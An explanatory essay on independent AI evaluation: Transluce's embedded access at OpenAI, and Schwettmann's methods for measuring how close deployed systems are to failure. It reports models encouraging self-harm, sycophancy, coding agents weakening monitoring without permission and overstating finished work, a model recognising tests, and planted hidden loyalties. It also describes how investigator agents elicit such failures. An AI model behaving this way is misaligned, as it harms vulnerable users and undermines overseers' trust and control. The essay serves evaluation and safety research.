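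Transluce says this is not comparable to employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, made a similar complaint about the whole programme in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). She said the assessors had very narrow scopes, only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees, and none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise. A company can evidently offer more, since a month earlier Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) had announced that METR was starting to receive employee-like access there.

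OpenAI told NPR that embedded evaluations had no standards yet and that it expected to deepen these relationships over time. But the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, had proposed standards in September. These included full editorial control for evaluators, no payment that depends on their findings, and openness about the access they receive. According to Transluce's *Governance*, Transluce founded and chairs the forum, so it helped write the standards for judging the terms it now works under.

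The pilot does well by those standards on payment and disclosure, but less clearly on editorial control. Transluce writes its own report and can tell readers if OpenAI's restrictions affected its conclusions, but OpenAI sees the report first and can ask for redactions. Transluce also has an incentive to stay on good terms with OpenAI, because the two organisations intend to arrange a broader assessment in early 2027 and have not finalised the details.

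The agreement also bars Transluce from publishing any results about internal-only models. The full findings go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, while the public will learn only about models that OpenAI has already released. In their letter, Schwettmann and Steinhardt said they wanted a public conversation about how to decide whether a model is safe to release, but Transluce can't contribute what it learns about a model until after that decision.

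## Oversight as measuring how close a system is to failure

A test before release can show only how a model behaves in situations the testers thought of. In her San Diego talk, Schwettmann argued that people also need to keep measuring AI systems while they are in use. The talk was about scalable oversight, meaning methods for supervising AI systems whose work is too large or too hard to check by hand. Researchers in this field have usually asked whether a model's answers match human judgments or whether it does its tasks accurately. Schwettmann asked how close the whole deployed system is to failing, including the model's users and the products it runs in. She called this a complement to the usual question.

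She borrowed the idea from *How Complex Systems Fail*, a short treatise by Richard Cook, a University of Chicago physician, on accidents in fields such as healthcare, transport and power generation. Its last principle is that running a hazardous system without failures requires "intimate contact with failure". Operators need to know where the "edge of the envelope" is, the point where performance starts to deteriorate, becomes hard to predict or is hard to recover. They also need to know whether their actions are moving the system towards that edge.

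On this view, even a model that matched human preferences perfectly would need measuring. Suppose a chatbot gives exactly the answers people want, and then the company adds a memory of past conversations. The old preference data doesn't cover how the chatbot behaves after a month of talking to the same lonely user. Cook argues more generally that safety is a property of systems, not of their components, and that changes bring new kinds of failure. A model with perfect answers in every possible situation would by definition have no failures to find, but nobody could know they had such a model without measuring it. In Axios' *Study* (2026), an article about Transluce's tests of chatbots on mental health, Schwettmann said, "There are always going to be failures." She proposed anticipating them rather than trying to build a perfect model.

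The analogy is weaker when it comes to correcting problems in real time. Cook's operators are experienced people who notice trouble and correct it as it happens, but usually nobody at an AI company is watching a conversation with a chatbot. Much of what a nurse or a pilot does on the spot therefore has to be done in advance, through measurement.

### Defining the behaviour

The first step in Schwettmann's plan is to define exactly what counts as a failure. Her example was sycophancy, which roughly means telling users what they want to hear, and she said that even people struggle to agree on a definition. Suppose a user shares a weak poem and the model praises it. One researcher might count any undeserved praise as sycophancy, while another might count only cases where the model changes its opinion after the user objects. They could report very different rates from the same transcripts.

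Docent, Transluce's tool for analysing transcripts, turns a loose description of this kind into a rubric, a written procedure for deciding whether a behaviour is present. According to Transluce's documentation, an AI agent reads a sample of the transcripts, drafts a rubric, points out ambiguous cases and asks the user questions. The user can also label examples that the draft got wrong, and the agent revises the rubric to fit. A language model then uses the finished rubric to judge every transcript in the collection. Transluce no longer recommends this as the main way to use Docent, which now drafts an analysis plan for the user to edit.

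Judges tend to read rubrics literally, and automated searches exploit any loophole. Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026), including Schwettmann, built a catalogue of strange model behaviours in *WeirdChat*. Their first judge for self-harm counted advice to put ice on the skin as harmful. The team had people label the transcripts the search found, and revised each rubric until the judge consistently agreed with them. This fixes loopholes, but it doesn't show that a different group of people would have chosen the same labels.

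Applying a rubric is easier than judging whether it describes the right thing. RAND researchers found that an AI grader with a single rubric matched or beat nonexpert human graders in several cases, at less than a thousandth of the cost. Experts should judge the rubric itself, and having it in writing gives them something specific to disagree with. Schwettmann suggested showing them the rubrics in sensitive areas.

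Docent can also find failures that come from the system around a model. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex scored 6.5 percentage points below the older GPT-5 Codex on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for AI agents. 3Blue1Brown's *Transluce*, a recruitment page for the lab, describes how Docent traced the drop to time-outs. The newer model ran out of time on 49 percent of attempts, compared with 29 percent for the older one. The benchmark's instructions did not mention a time limit. Someone who saw only the scores might have concluded that the newer model was worse at the tasks.

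### Finding what triggers it

Once there is a rubric, Transluce trains an investigator agent to find realistic situations in which the subject model shows the behaviour. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (Li, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025), which Schwettmann co-wrote, describes an early version. The researchers trained models to write prompts that would produce a target behaviour, using a training objective that pushed the models to try new strategies instead of repeating one. The investigators succeeded on every item in a subset of AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, and got the subject model to make things up 85 percent of the time.

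The later agents are trained with reinforcement learning. An agent tries a prompt, the judge scores the subject model's response against the rubric, and training makes high-scoring prompts more likely. This works badly for rare behaviours. Suppose a prompt produces the behaviour once in 10,000 responses. The chance that 1,000 responses contain no examples is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90 percent. The agent would almost always get no reward, and it couldn't tell this prompt from one that never produces the behaviour. It would need about 30,000 responses to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one example.

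Transluce's report *Surfacing Pathological Behaviors in Language Models* deals with this by using a propensity bound, or PRBO, which is a lower bound on how often and how strongly a model's responses meet a criterion. A second model, called the proposal model, supplies the responses. It can produce the behaviour much more often than the subject model does, so the calculation has to correct for the difference. Let p(y|x) be the probability that the subject model gives response y to prompt x, q(y|x) the probability that the proposal model does, and s(y) a score from 0 to 1 for how well y meets the criterion. The standard bound of this type is:

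log E_p[s(y)] ≥ E_q[log s(y) + log p(y|x) − log q(y|x)]

E_p is an average over the subject model's responses, and E_q is an average over the proposal model's. Researchers want to know the left side, which is the average score of the subject model's own responses, on a log scale. On the right, the first term is higher for responses that fit the criterion. The other two terms lower the total for responses that the proposal model writes readily but the subject model would hardly ever give. The inequality holds because the log of an average is never smaller than the average of the logs.

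In the toy case, an ideal proposal model would write only responses that show the behaviour, in the same proportions as the subject model. Every sample would then give log(1/10,000), or about −9.2. If the agent improved the prompt so that the behaviour appeared once in 1,000 responses, the value would rise to −6.9. The agent would get credit for the improvement even though it might still not have seen the subject model misbehave. The value is a fairly literal measure of how close the model is to failure, because it rises as a prompt makes the behaviour more likely.

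Real proposal models are imperfect, so the bound may be far below the true value. A low bound is therefore poor evidence of safety, although a high one is good evidence of a problem if the judge is right. The bound also combines frequency and strength, so a model that fully meets the criterion in one response out of 100 has the same average score as one that meets it very slightly every time.

The researchers trained their agents on Llama 3.1 and 4, Qwen 2.5 and DeepSeek-V3. According to 3Blue1Brown, the agents found previously unknown behaviours, including models that encouraged self-harm in response to prompts that seemed ordinary. In San Diego, Schwettmann showed one of these cases, which she called "L for living". The investigator had learned to play an anxious, depressed user, and Qwen encouraged that user to self-harm. She said the behaviour was rare but "the kind of thing we'd want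 to know about". MIT News quotes Levy, who wrote in WIRED that Schwettmann co-founded Transluce "to further study such phenomena".

*WeirdChat* shows that newer models have similar problems. Chowdhury and colleagues found more than 1,300 patterns of behaviour in six open-weight models and released over 175,000 transcripts. Some patterns were harmless, such as DeepSeek-V4-Flash answering an English question about ethics in Russian. Others were dangerous. One reply encouraged a seriously ill user to end his life and then gave him a crisis line number. When the team sampled many more responses to each kind of prompt, the behaviours appeared in anywhere from 1 percent of responses to nearly all of them. One weakness is that the judge, Gemma 4 31B, was also one of the six models tested, so it graded some of its own responses.

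Each of these tests used a single user prompt. Cook argues that catastrophes require several small failures to combine, so a single bad reply may be only one part of the failure Schwettmann wants to anticipate. Longer conversations are closer to what she described.

### Working out which failures matter

The next step is to change one feature of a triggering situation at a time and see how the responses change. Schwettmann called Transluce's work on this preliminary. In *Propensity Inference*, a similar study from the UK's AI Security Institute, Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues measured how 12 features of a model's environment affected its tendency to take unauthorised actions. They also took precautions against circular analysis, which means using the same data to choose and test a hypothesis.

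Investigator agents are especially prone to this problem. An agent keeps a prompt because it triggers the behaviour unusually well, so almost any edit is likely to weaken it. If changing the user's age, job and punctuation each halves the behaviour's rate, all three may look like causes when the original wording just happened to work well. Researchers can check whether they are causes by testing the same features in situations the agent didn't select.

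Even a reliable trigger may hardly ever come up in real life. Schwettmann acknowledged that her earlier steps don't show how likely a situation is. The overall rate of a behaviour depends on both numbers:

P(behaviour) = Σ P(situation) × P(behaviour | situation)

Suppose one situation triggers a failure half the time but occurs in one conversation out of ten million. Another triggers it one time in 1,000 but occurs in one conversation out of 100. The second causes 200 times as many failures, although the first would make a much more alarming example in a talk.

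This also means that some published rates don't show how often users will meet a behaviour. Anthropic's tool Bloom, for example, generates test scenarios for a behaviour and reports the share in which a model scores at least 7 out of 10 for showing it. Anthropic used Bloom to compare 16 frontier models on four behaviours, including sabotage and delusional sycophancy. Bloom's rates can rank the models on the generated scenarios.

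Real user data is the most direct way to find out, but the answer depends on which users it comes from. *WeirdChat* and Bloom create the situations they study, while *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* reports on real coding sessions. In the SWE-chat collection, agents seriously weakened monitoring or review without permission in 1.9 percent of 4,990 sessions, compared with 0.0 percent of 3,671 transcripts from Transluce. Serious overselling, such as calling unfinished work done, appeared in 1.8 percent of the SWE-chat sessions and 0.1 percent of Transluce's. A company that checked only one group of users could badly misjudge the risk to another.

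Small samples are a further problem, because a model may behave well in a test and still fail among billions of requests. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimate how likely each test query is to produce a bad response, then use the highest of these probabilities to forecast the risk at a much larger scale. The forecast still depends on test queries that resemble the ones people will send.

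When evaluators can't see user data, Schwettmann suggests simulating the users instead. In 2026, Transluce ran more than 50,000 conversations between dozens of models and simulated users who had suicidal thoughts, psychosis or mania. OpenAI and Anthropic looked for patterns in real chats and sent Transluce anonymised summaries, which it used to make the simulated users more realistic. Axios reported that newer models were far less likely than older ones to encourage suicide explicitly or reinforce delusions. But most were still too willing to help with farewell notes or fiction about suicide when the user's distress should have been apparent.

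Simulating users is a good way to compare models, since every model faces the same kinds of users. It is less reliable for estimating how often real people are harmed, because the simulation may miss something about them. Transluce also has to trust the companies' summaries, which is awkward for a lab founded on the view that companies shouldn't be the main judges of their own safety.

### Using the results

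Schwettmann's last step is shared infrastructure, so that many groups can make these measurements, combine the results and agree on how to respond. This was the least developed part of the talk, and she promised details in early 2026. In August, she told Axios that Transluce planned to open-source its mental-health evaluation tools by the end of the year. Shared tools would let groups compare results, but someone would still have to decide how many failures are too many and who has to act.

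She also said developers could use the measurements to improve a system, for example by giving it better reward signals in training. Goodhart's law is a risk here too. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls a proxy measure "hackable" if optimising it makes the true outcome worse than under the original policy. Suppose a rubric for suicide risk checks whether the model expresses concern and offers a crisis line. Training a model to score well on it could produce one that does both but still writes the farewell note. Transluce found this combination of helpful and harmful content increasingly often, although its results don't show that such training was the cause.

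One remedy in *Correlated Proxies* is to penalise a model during training for moving too far from its original behaviour. A penalty of the right size guarantees a minimum improvement in the true outcome, but the right size depends on how closely the proxy tracks that outcome, which is hard to know for something like sycophancy. Developers could also reserve some rubrics and investigators for audits rather than training. They would lose some chances to fix the model but would have a more trustworthy measure of whether the other fixes had worked.

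### What this means for interpretability

Everything Schwettmann proposed in San Diego could be done by sending a model prompts and reading its responses, and she didn't mention neurons. This was a change of emphasis from her earlier research, which she continued. Her group published its concept decoders, which read a model's activations, that same month.

Neel Nanda's mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind was changing direction at about the same time. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) said the team had moved away from seeking a near-complete reverse-engineering of models. It now chose tasks that it could test on current models and that had a plausible connection to safety. In 2024 the team had spent months improving the scores of sparse autoencoders without learning much about whether they were useful. On practical tasks, sparse autoencoders were good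 at suggesting unexpected explanations, but simpler methods did better when the researchers already knew which concept they wanted to detect or change.

That result fits Schwettmann's plan quite well. A rubric starts from a behaviour that someone can already describe, so a behavioural test may be enough to find it. Looking inside the model is more useful when nobody knows what to look for, or when a test has found something nobody can explain. Chowdhury and colleagues don't know why DeepSeek answered in Russian, and they suggest interpretability tools as one way to find out. A developer who knew the cause might be able to fix a whole group of related failures instead of one prompt.

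Cook's principles partly support the case against full reverse engineering, since a complete account of a model's neurons would still leave out its users and the product around it. But behavioural tests can also miss important things. Nanda described how Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour and found none, but the model had recognised that it was in a test. Anthropic's researchers compared its activations on prompts about being tested with those on prompts about talking to a real user, and subtracted the difference. The model then seemed to stop treating the evaluation as a test, so they could try to measure its behaviour again. The method was very simple and did not come close to fully explaining the model, but it required access to the activations.

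If a model can tell a simulated user from a real one, a failure rate of zero may show only how it behaves when it thinks someone is testing it. More realistic simulations should help, but evaluators can't be sure that they are realistic enough. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to measure how much an auditing method misses. The researchers built 56 models with behaviours, such as a secret loyalty to a country, that the models don't admit to when asked. Because the researchers planted these behaviours, they can count how many an investigator finds by prompting alone and how many more it finds by looking inside the models.
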